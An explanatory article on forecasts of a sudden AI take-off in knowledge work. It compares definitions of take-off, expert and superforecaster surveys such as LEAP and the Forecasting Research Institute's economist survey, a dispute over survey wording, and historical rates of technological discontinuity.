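# The chance of a sudden AI take-off that automates most knowledge work

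## What counts as a sudden take-off in knowledge work?

An AI take-off is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from matching people at part of cognitive work to matching or exceeding them at nearly all of it. Knowledge work is paid, mainly mental work that a person could do through a computer, such as bookkeeping, programming, legal drafting or market research. A take-off in knowledge work would be sudden if it lasted a few years or less. AI researchers, economists and professional forecasters have tried to estimate how likely this is, and the dates they give are decades apart.

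Part of that spread comes from disagreement about the technology, and part comes from people conflating three questions. The first is when an AI system will exist that can do most knowledge work. The capability date for a given share of knowledge work is the date when a system exists that can do that share. The second question is how long the take-off will last, meaning the period from AI that can do a small part of the work to AI that can do nearly all of it. The third is how long the adoption lag will be, meaning the delay between the capability date for most of the work and employers actually using AI for it.

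Views on the three can combine in any way. One person might expect little before 2045 and then a two-year take-off. Another might expect long, gradual progress to produce very capable AI by 2030, but office work to have changed little by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, points out that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast its effects. A researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. A new capability will probably exist first inside the company that built it, so outsiders may only learn of it later.

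Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that much of today's dispute about the dangers of AI stems from disagreement over how fast AGI would change the world. Cotra thinks many people who are relaxed about those dangers now expect AGI soon, but expect its effects to unfold very slowly.

### Speed and discontinuity

A change can be very fast without any break in the trend. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), a catalogue of the competing terms, borrows a test for breaks from the researcher Katja Grace. An advance is a discontinuity if it pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the old rate.

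If a test score has risen by 4 points a year and a new system adds 40 points at once, the jump is a ten-year discontinuity. If the score has instead doubled every year, from 5 to 10 to 20 to 40, and then doubles again to 80, the last step also adds 40 points, but it continues the earlier trend and so is not a discontinuity. Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity therefore depends on which trend one extends, and Barnett concedes that this choice is hard. Someone who projected the 19th century from the progress of the 18th would have missed the industrial revolution.

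In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Tom Davidson, who has written at length on take-off speeds, does not expect a break in the trend of AI progress. He still expects AI to go from the level of a human expert in AI research to vastly superhuman in less than a year, because AI that does AI research would speed up the whole trend.

Many writers say "slow take-off" when they mean a smooth one, which is misleading. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth take-off could well finish sooner than an abrupt one, since AI would be helping to build better AI throughout. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, use clearer terms, with "crashing waves" for abrupt jumps on narrow sets of tasks and "rising tides" for broad and continuous improvement. They collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers,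 covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and found mostly rising tides. This is evidence that progress is mostly continuous, but continuous progress can still be fast.

### Tasks and jobs

Most measures of AI's abilities count tasks, but the public usually asks about jobs. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, illustrate the difference with a data scientist whose work has five steps: define the business question, fetch the data, build the analysis, draft the report and present the findings. Suppose AI fetches the data, builds the analysis and drafts the report in a single run, and the data scientist checks only the report. Fetching and analysis are automated, since no person touches them. Drafting is "augmented" because a person verifies the result. Defining the question and presenting the findings remain manual. AI carries out three of the five steps,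 and the company still employs a data scientist.

Joining steps into one run matters because the person checks once per run, however many steps it contains. In an invented example, each of the three middle steps takes 30 minutes by hand, setting up and checking an AI run takes 20 minutes, and a failure means starting the whole run again. If AI succeeds at each step 55% of the time, a single AI step takes 20/0.55, or about 36 minutes on average, and a run of all three takes 20/0.55³, or about 120 minutes. The worker does better to spend 90 minutes doing all three by hand. If the success rate rises to 65%, the run of three takes about 73 minutes, so the worker does better to hand all three steps to AI, even though a single AI step, at about 31 minutes, is still slightly slower than doing it by hand.

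So a steady improvement in AI can leave a workplace unchanged for some time and then reorganise it abruptly. Demirer and colleagues derive such thresholds in general form. They also find, in data on how people use AI, that AI does a smaller share of the work when the steps that suit it are scattered through the workflow. This is a problem for "exposure scores", which rate an occupation by the share of its tasks that AI could help with. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of these measures, accepts that a score which treats tasks as independent will wrongly identify which jobs are at risk.

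Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI systems, have a similar limit. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, examined three tests of digital work and concluded that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. One of the three, the Remote Labor Index, does use complete freelance projects. Human evaluators compare each AI product with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best system passed on 2.5% of projects when the index began in October 2025 and on 16.1% by mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Even these projects leave out part of a job, because someone has already decided what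 the client needs and written it down.

The distinction also affects survey results. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Machines that can do every task could presumably do every occupation, so much of the 69-year gap must come from the wording of the questions.

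### Three definitions of take-off

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined take-off as the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far exceeding the combined intellect of humanity. A fast take-off lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate take-off was likely.

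Bostrom's definition starts measuring too late to capture the automation of knowledge work. AI could take forty years to go from doing a tenth of knowledge work to doing all of it, and a "fast take-off" in Bostrom's sense could still happen the week after. Cotra adds that both ends of the interval are loosely defined. People with the shortest timelines often mean a weaker kind of AGI, and measuring from a weaker system makes the same take-off look longer.

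Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed an economic definition in 2018. A take-off is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year period in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Even a slow take-off would be rapid compared with growth of 3% a year, at which an economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* checked historical estimates for any doubling that was not preceded by another at most four times as long. The only apparent cases were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, less certainly, between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

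A reply to the post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives a simple model of the line between slow and fast take-off. AI substitutes perfectly for people, so total output is human output, fixed at 1, plus AI output, which triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output also reaches 1, because the total then goes from 2 to 4 in a year. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and the total was 1.01, so the total has since grown by a factor of 1.98, just short of doubling. If AI output grew 2.5-fold a year instead, the total would almost triple in the four years before the one-year doubling, which makes the take-off slow. If it grew fourfold, the total would rise by only half in those four years, which makes the take-off fast, even though AI output follows a smooth exponential in every case.

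An advantage of Christiano's definition is that statisticians already measure output. Its weakness is that output depends on how widely AI is used as well as on what it can do. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that economic growth is overrated as a measure, partly because AI could become extremely capable before it was used widely enough to affect the figures.

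In a 2023 report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson measures take-off as the number of years between AI that could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. AI could readily automate a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their systems and workflows, and could make them within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires. The 20% starting point is a judgement call. Davidson thought that a single success such as self-driving vehicles might take AI past 5%, and that AI might already have transformed the economy by 50%.

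Of the three, Davidson's best fits a take-off in knowledge work, because both ends of its interval are defined by what work AI is able to do. But "cognitive tasks" include the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber working out what is behind a wall, so 100% is a somewhat higher bar than all knowledge work. Other forecasters use different end points. For example, the AI Futures Project uses TED-AI, which is AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses a written "rapid scenario" for 2030.

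### One history, three verdicts

In one hypothetical scenario, AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in 2028, 80% in 2029 and 100% in 2030, and it reaches superintelligence in 2033. Employers are cautious and use AI for only 20% of cognitive tasks by 2036 and 80% by 2042. World output doubles between 2036 and 2040, and first doubles within a single year in 2044.

| Definition | Clock starts | Clock stops | Verdict on this history |
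|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI (2030) | Superintelligence (2033) | Moderate: three years |
| Christiano | Four-year doubling of output (complete in 2040) | One-year doubling of output (2044) | Slow: the four-year doubling came first |
| Davidson | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks (2028) | AI could do 100% (2030) | Fast: two years, against Davidson's median of three |

An office worker in this history would not notice the take-off while it happened, because the adoption lag for 80% of tasks is thirteen years. The take-off also need not be much of a discontinuity. If the share of tasks AI could do had doubled every year up to 2028, continuing that trend would have given 40% in 2029 and 80% in 2030. AI reached 80% in 2029, one year earlier than the trend implied.

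Suppose every capability date stays the same, but employers hold back until 2040 and then all adopt AI together, so that output goes from ordinary growth straight to a one-year doubling. Christiano's definition would then classify the take-off as fast instead of slow, although nothing about the AI has changed. If shortages of energy and materials instead kept output from ever doubling within a year, Barnett would call the outcome "no takeoff", even if superintelligence arrived in 2033.

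### How to read a forecast

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of the full report, Davidson gives about a 25% chance to a take-off of under one year, 50% to under three years and 80% to under ten, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100. A probability of 25% means that, across many judgements made with the same confidence, the event should happen about one time in four, so a single outcome can neither confirm nor refute it. The median of three years has half the probability on either side, but it doesn't show how long or short a take-off might be. The full report gives a 10% chance that take-off lasts more than twenty years. Similarly, a forecaster whose median date is 2035 thinks a later date as likely as an earlier one. (In a survey, "the median expert" is the respondent in the middle, and few others may hold similar views.) Because Davidson's figures assume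 AGI by 2100, removing that assumption requires multiplying them by the probability that it holds. Someone who accepts the 25% but gives AGI by 2100 only an 80% chance should give 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, to AGI arriving by 2100 after a take-off of under a year. That 20% covers every year up to 2100, and the chance for the next five years could be far smaller.

A forecast of take-off length may come directly from a model or include a person's judgment. In the Open Philanthropy report, the middle 80% of take-offs simulated by Davidson's growth model lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson's own range was wider, at 0.3 to 20 years, because he adjusted by eye for things the model omits, including sudden jumps near AGI and delays in deployment. Adding a median start date to a median duration need not give the median end date, because in the model, AGI that is easier to build tends to come sooner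 and after a shorter take-off.

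## What chance do expert panels give it?

Economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gave, on average, a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI by the end of 2030. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Those in this study had either placed in the top 2% in one year of a US intelligence agency's tournament or achieved very accurate results on the site Good Judgment Open, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title.

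Respondents imagined a mixed panel of experts choosing, at the end of 2030, which of three written scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid) best matched the world. They then gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice.

| Group | Slow (mean) | Moderate (mean) | Rapid (mean) | Rapid (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% | 10% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% | 15% |
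| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% | 10% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% | 19% |

AI experts put the chance of the rapid scenario only two percentage points higher than economists did, and answers varied much more within each group than between them. A quarter of the economists gave the scenario a chance of 20% or more, and another quarter gave it about 7% or less. The higher answers pull the economists' mean above their median.

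These views also come only from people who chose to reply. The researchers sent roughly 2,200 invitations, including duplicates, to people at AI companies, and the sample included only 27 industry professionals. They reweighted the economists' answers to correct for this kind of bias, but reweighting can account only for characteristics they could observe.

### What the rapid scenario contains

In the rapid scenario, AI at least matches every freelance software engineer, customer service worker, paralegal and administrative worker, such as a bookkeeper. AI researchers finish in days, weeks or months what used to take years. A single AI agent can write a novel of Pulitzer Prize quality, turn it into a film, negotiate the contracts and launch the marketing campaigns, while other agents run the publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive. An ability counts only if AI is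 about as reliable as professionals doing the same work and the computing costs no more than a suitable professional would have earned in 2025 for the same time.

The rapid scenario covers most of what people mean by the automation of knowledge work, but it also covers a lot of physical work. In it, robots can find their way around any home in the world and fix the plumbing while they do the dishes, factory robots handle the most dexterous jobs, and self-driving cars are 99.9% safer than human drivers. A respondent who expected AI to master office work by 2030 while robots lagged behind might reasonably have put more weight on the moderate scenario. But the imaginary panel only has to pick the best match of the three, so a world that fell well short of the rapid scenario would still count as rapid if the panel judged the moderate one a worse match.

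Respondents were told to consider what AI could do, whether or not anyone was using it, so the 14% is a forecast about when AI will have those capabilities. The same economists forecast growth close to its historical trend, partly because they expect companies to adopt AI slowly.

The scenario is also an imperfect test of suddenness because it describes the world only at the end of 2030. AI could meet it by improving steadily until then or by leaping ahead in the last six months, but a two-year take-off beginning in 2031 would not count. Even steady progress would have to be fast, though. When the survey opened in October 2025, the best AI system could complete 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If AI went from there to outperforming every freelance programmer, paralegal and bookkeeper in about five years, most people would call that a fast take-off. The economists'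 figure is best read as a rough chance that a fast take-off will be complete, or nearly so, by the end of 2030.

The chance of a smaller but still disruptive change is much higher. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person up to five days. A company could probably replace nearly all of its customer service team, and executives can hand over operational projects that last several days. Karger and colleagues found that the average economist gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61%. Economists therefore think it more likely than not that AI could take over large parts of several office occupations by 2030, but they give only a small chance to AI that could take over nearly all of them.

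Before asking for probabilities, the researchers told respondents that an earlier panel had given average probabilities of about 30% for slow progress, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. This may have influenced the answers, because people often stay close to a number they have just seen. Most of these respondents went well below 22% for the rapid scenario, and they might have gone even lower without that prompt.

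### The disputed 23%

The earlier figures came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from industry and 68 economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, the average expert's figure for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute originally reported as the chance that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble that scenario.

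However, the researchers had not asked for that chance. They had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. In titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
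- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Elections show why the answers differ. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Suppose a respondent believes that rapid progress has a 20% chance. The respondent expects 80 out of 100 panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10 to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10, or 24%, which is higher than the respondent's actual belief. The institute penalises the square of the error, so the best answer is this average. If it penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 10%, the share expected in the more likely case.

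Inferring a respondent's belief from a published share is harder, because the result depends on how well they expect the panel to judge.

| Panellists who choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panellists who choose "rapid" if it is not | Belief implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in 100 | None | 23% |
| 80 in 100 | 10 in 100 | 19% |
| 90 in 100 | 20 in 100 | 4% |
| 60 in 100 | None | 38% |

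Probably few respondents did any such arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what respondents had to estimate. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. If most people simply gave their own probability of rapid progress, 23% means roughly what the institute first reported, but nobody can tell how many did. titotal concludes that this result should always carry a caveat.

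The institute changed its report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question would have no agreed answer to score forecasters against, while a vote would. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that some people will call progress rapid whatever happens, and that their prediction of what their peers will say is more useful than their own verdict. titotal agreed that scoreable questions have value, but objected that a single number mixes a person's view of AI with their view of the panel. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and then adding a scoreable question about the vote, which would take little extra work and would have prevented the dispute.

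The later survey of economists was better worded because it asked for an actual probability, but this was the probability that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice, not that rapid progress would happen. A respondent who answered 14% and thought the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong, whether or not progress was rapid, would believe that rapid progress had only a 5% chance (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14). When an event is unlikely, even a small chance of a false alarm can account for most of the answer.

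Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the wording problem, also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Bouchard put the chance of such abilities by 2030 below one in a thousand, and noted that the median forecast on the site Metaculus for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Respondents who expected less progress could still choose the slow scenario as the best match, but describing so much progress as "slow" may make the moderate scenario look like a cautious middle option.

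Connacher Murphy, one of the survey's designers, replied that some respondents had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Bouchard's estimate for software now looks far too low. By May 2026 the best AI system could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The objection is stronger for robots, but they matter less for knowledge work.

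### What LEAP's experts said in 2026

LEAP put the three scenarios to its panel again between 9 February and 2 March 2026, in a shortened version of the economists' survey. The median expert gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the median in the other survey. The median superforecaster gave it 15%.

Karger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the gap. Economists made up 57% of the experts in their survey but only 23% in LEAP, and the surveys ran at different times. The mix of professions can't fully explain the gap, because the median economist in LEAP also gave 20%, against 10% for the median economist in their survey. Timing may matter more. Some people in their survey answered as early as October, while everyone in LEAP answered after a further winter of AI progress. But the economists in the two surveys were different people, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone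 changed their mind.

The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included the survey question that fits knowledge work best. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is human performance in 2025, and running the AI may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same article describes AGI differently, as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

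The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Without the assumption that AGI arrives this century, the experts' chances fall to about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065 (each figure multiplied by 0.8). The chance then passes 50% in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date of 2050. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

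The result is hard to reconcile with the panel's answers in February, when the median expert gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance by 2030. Two months later, the median expert gave about the same chance to AGI by 2039, although the rapid scenario, in which AI can run companies, outdo every freelance programmer and repair the plumbing, seems to describe AGI or something very close to it. Part of the explanation is that the AGI definition is strict. A single office occupation in which AI still falls short is enough to delay the date, whereas the rapid scenario only has to be the nearest of three descriptions. The format probably matters too, because people tend to give each of three options a noticeable share, but when asked for a year they can place most of their probability decades away. The AGI question is the better guide to the chance that AI can do nearly all knowledge work, because it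 covers that work specifically and leaves out robots. The answers to it suggest that the median expert's chance for 2030 is well below 20%.

The same wave also asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, but the institute's published highlights leave out the answers.

None of these questions was about how long a take-off would last, but another question in the eighth wave gives a hint. Panellists predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The median expert's forecasts therefore put about twenty years between AI that can reliably do a day's programming and AI that outperforms most professionals in every office occupation. That is a gradual transition, even though both dates concern only what AI can do. Someone who expects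 a sudden take-off would put the two dates much closer together.

Forecasts of AI's effect on society look less gradual. LEAP uses the statistician Nate Silver's scale, on which level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 9 or 10 by 2040. Among experts who had also answered in the summer of 2025, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. The 35% is higher than the forecast chance of AGI by 2039, perhaps because it is a mean, which a minority with high estimates can raise, and because AI could transform society while still failing in a few occupations.

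An earlier wave, in November and December 2025, asked about signs that AI was speeding up its own development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the researchers designed the questions around the claim that such a speed-up would cause an explosion of AI capabilities. One question asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and 5% by the end of 2027. Superforecasters' median date was a year later, and the public's was a year earlier. Such companies could mean that a few people can direct AI to do work that once needed thousands, but their reported values might reflect only investors' high hopes, so the question is a weak measure of automation.

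### Would automated AI research speed up progress?

In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey that asked more directly about speed. It had only 18 participants, 8 with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. The survey asked about "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

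Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Because effective compute grows by multiplication, this threefold acceleration would mean cubing the annual growth factor. If effective compute had grown tenfold each year, for example, it would have grown a millionfold in six years, and matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year.

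The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The researchers then asked how their estimates would change if AI showed particular research abilities by 2027. Assuming AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete on such projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration.

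Success on a set of day-long research tasks changed few participants' forecasts, because many already expected it by 2027. A consensus among experts that AI could replace human researchers had a much larger effect. In that case the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, although some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. If someone puts the chance of an acceleration at only 20% overall, but above 50% once AI can replace researchers, they must think there is less than a 40% chance that AI will reach that point in time. Much of the experts' doubt was therefore about whether AI would become good enough at research within a few years.

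The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The researchers asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts tended to treat a threefold acceleration as a sign that AGI had arrived, whereas many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extreme changes.

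With eight people in a group, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth answers, so one person changing their mind can move it. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science. On several questions, participants' answers differed by a factor of a thousand or more. The 20% and 8% are best treated as examples of what informed people think, and are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

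### Every task or every occupation

The largest surveys of AI researchers are older. AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The latest round, reported by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others, drew on thousands of people who had published AI research. Its median dates were 2047 for automating every task and 2116 for automating all labour, a gap of 69 years.

The two questions are closer in meaning than those dates suggest. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, says AI reaches the first milestone once machines working without human help can do all tasks better and more cheaply than people. It reaches the second once machines could be built to do the same for every whole occupation. Both milestones concern feasibility, not adoption, yet respondents put the second much later.

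| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

These are median answers before any statistical processing. The wording of the question also had a second effect. Half of the respondents were given a probability and asked for a number of years, while the other half were given a number of years and asked for a probability. For every task, the 50% point was 20 years away with the first method and 40 years away with the second.

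The word "occupation" may make people think of surgeons and judges, and of the parts of a job that a list of tasks leaves out. Neither date deserves much trust on its own. Adamczewski combines the two questions and gets a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, but is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement. The range of opinion is more informative. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. For the automation of every occupation by 2080 or 2100, many respondents gave answers near zero and many others near 100%, so a median between them would represent almost nobody's view.

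### The surveys compared

No panel directly estimated the chance of a sudden take-off in knowledge work. The scenario surveys fix a date and include robots. LEAP's AGI question covers knowledge work but leaves out speed, while METR's question covers speed but measures the growth of effective compute. In the table below, the figures for AGI by 2039, 2047 and 2050 are the published conditional forecasts multiplied by 0.8. The first-wave LEAP figure is a predicted share of votes, so it is not directly comparable with the probabilities.

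| Who answered, and when | Event | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 economists, October 2025 to February 2026 (Karger and colleagues) | "Rapid" is a future panel's most common choice | End of 2030 | Mean 14%, median 10% |
| 52 AI experts, same survey | Same | End of 2030 | Mean 16%, median 15% |
| 38 superforecasters, same survey | Same | End of 2030 | Mean 13%, median 10% |
| LEAP experts, summer 2025 (Murphy and colleagues) | Share of panellists who choose "rapid" | End of 2030 | Mean 23% of the vote |
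| 231 LEAP experts, February to March 2026 | Rapid scenario | End of 2030 | Median 20% |
| 55 LEAP superforecasters, February to March 2026 | Rapid scenario | End of 2030 | Median 15% |
| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panellists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2039 / 2050 / before 2100 | About 20% / about 40% / 80% |
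| LEAP superforecasters, April to May 2026 | Same | 2047 / before 2100 | About 40% / 80% |
| 8 AI forecasting experts, 2025 (METR) | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years | Before 2029 | Median 20% |
| 10 superforecasters, 2025 | Same | Before 2029 | Median 8% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Adamczewski) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Within 10 years | Median 10% |
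| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Within 10 years | Median 0% |

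## Do technologies advance in jumps, and has AI done so?

Technologies do jump far ahead of their earlier trends, but rarely. The fullest count comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers extended until 2020. They wanted to know how often technologies in general have jumped, to use that rate as a first estimate for AI before looking at AI itself.

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of abrupt advances, many of them replies to questions on Facebook and Quora, according to a note on method by AI Impacts (2019). They studied 21 cases and found 38 trends with usable historical data. They measured each jump as the years of progress it represented at the earlier rate, minus the years since the last record, so 100 years of progress in five years counted as a jump of 95 years. They called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years,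 and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record could not plausibly be a continuation of it.

The size of a technological jump, measured in years of earlier progress, depends heavily on when one thinks the old trend ended. Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The highest temperature at which any known material could do this had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen produced a jump of about 57 kelvin, equal to 140 years of progress at that rate. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, and at that pace the same gain would have taken only ten years. The size also depends on the shape of the trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a curve that steepens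 faster than an exponential.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty contained a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 12 contained one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all of the large, robust jumps, and the paper describes each as contributing more than another century of the earlier trend would have. The events include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor.

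Twelve trends out of 38 is 32%, which is far too high as a base rate because people had suggested these cases for looking abrupt. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* offers a rougher alternative, finding a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. If closer study confirmed a third of those, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%.

Historical rates of technological jumps cover long periods, but a forecaster usually cares about the next few years. AI Impacts found about one large, robust jump per thousand years in the average trend, which would give a 0.5% chance in any five years. But many of those years had few new records, and AI has many, so the chance can also be calculated per record. Large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points, so if AI set twenty records in five years, the chance that at least one was such a jump would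 be about one in four. The two estimates differ by a factor of fifty, and neither method is obviously right for AI.

### Records and usefulness

Nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in cost-effectiveness, although its evidence was weak. Similarly, the 1858 telegraph cable put the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic 2,085 years ahead of trend. But a broader measure of telecommunications, the amount of data multiplied by the distance it travels, had no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015.

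Engineers can often improve one quality a lot by sacrificing others. AI Impacts classed 16 of its measures as features of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 11 of these had a large jump. Another six measures were closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and none of these had a large jump. Six is a small sample, but the pattern matters for AI because a benchmark score is more like a feature, while the share of knowledge work that AI can do is closer to the purpose.

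AI's earlier record contains no large jump. Between 1984 and 2018, chess programs' ratings never jumped by as much as ten years of progress at the previous rate. Image recognition didn't jump that much in 2012 either, when the neural network AlexNet won a major competition, although there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

### Could one missing component unlock general ability?

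Base rates from other technologies, such as ships and superconductors, aren't decisive if intelligence develops differently. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that it does. He thought general intelligence needs several components that work together. A system that lacks one of them may perform poorly however good the others are, so adding the last one could improve it far more than any earlier step did. His main evidence is human evolution. Humans have been to the Moon, although their brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzees' brains and have a similar structure.

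Hanson replied that ability comes from a large stock of separate tools and pieces of knowledge, each adding a little. On this view, no single insight is worth much without the rest, so a project with one good idea can't get far ahead of everyone else. Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that before anyone builds a system with the crucial component working well, someone will probably build one with it working badly. Even the bad version would be valuable, so companies would build, sell and improve it before the good version arrived, and the final step would be small.

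Christiano also has a good answer to the evidence from chimpanzees. Evolution never selected them for science or engineering, so their inability to do either shows little about how smoothly those abilities would grow if someone were trying to improve them, as AI companies are. Culture matters too, because people with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a rocket. But this answer works best for abilities that companies can measure and sell, and an ability that nobody is testing for could still appear suddenly.

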